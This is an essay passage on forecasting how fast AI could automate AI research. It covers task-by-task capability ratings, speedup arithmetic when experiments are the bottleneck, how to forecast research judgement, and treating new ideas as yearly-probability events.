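A single curve for "research ability" would mix tasks that AI already does well with tasks on which it has barely improved. Epoch AI's *Toward an O*NET for AI R&D* instead divides the work of an AI company into more than sixty tasks and rates how far current systems automate each one. A forecaster could extrapolate these ratings separately, starting with tasks that a computer can score quickly and exactly. For those tasks, the forecaster could base predictions on success rates at several budgets, with failures included.

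Forecasts also depend on how far extra thinking can replace experiments. Suppose coding and analysis take half of a project's time and waiting for experiments takes the other half. If agents do the coding and analysis ten times as fast but the experiments take as long as before, the project runs 1.8 times as fast, and even faster agents could never make it run twice as fast. In Cotra's model, researchers can use more thought to get by with fewer experiments, so the same tenfold increase in labour makes the project 3.2 times as fast, and a hundredfold increase makes it 10 times as fast. The two assumptions give similar results for small gains in labour but very different results for large ones. Data on how laboratories divide their computing between experiments and AI labour would help to choose between them.

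Judgement needs its own forecast, based on how often experts accept the questions agents choose and the conclusions they draw. Two rejected papers are too few to establish a trend. Repeating the test by Kirgis and colleagues with a few dozen unpublished papers for each generation of models could establish one, and would show whether judgement improves along with engineering or lags behind it.

New ideas are better treated as events with a yearly probability than as points on a curve. A forecaster might give a 10 per cent chance each year to a method that makes training ten times as efficient, then ask how much AI raises that chance. The Unique Games proof and the matrix exponent result suggest that AI can raise it a lot in mathematics, where a proof checker can establish whether an idea works. In AI research, new training methods must be tested in large, noisy experiments, so the probability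 could rise much more slowly.
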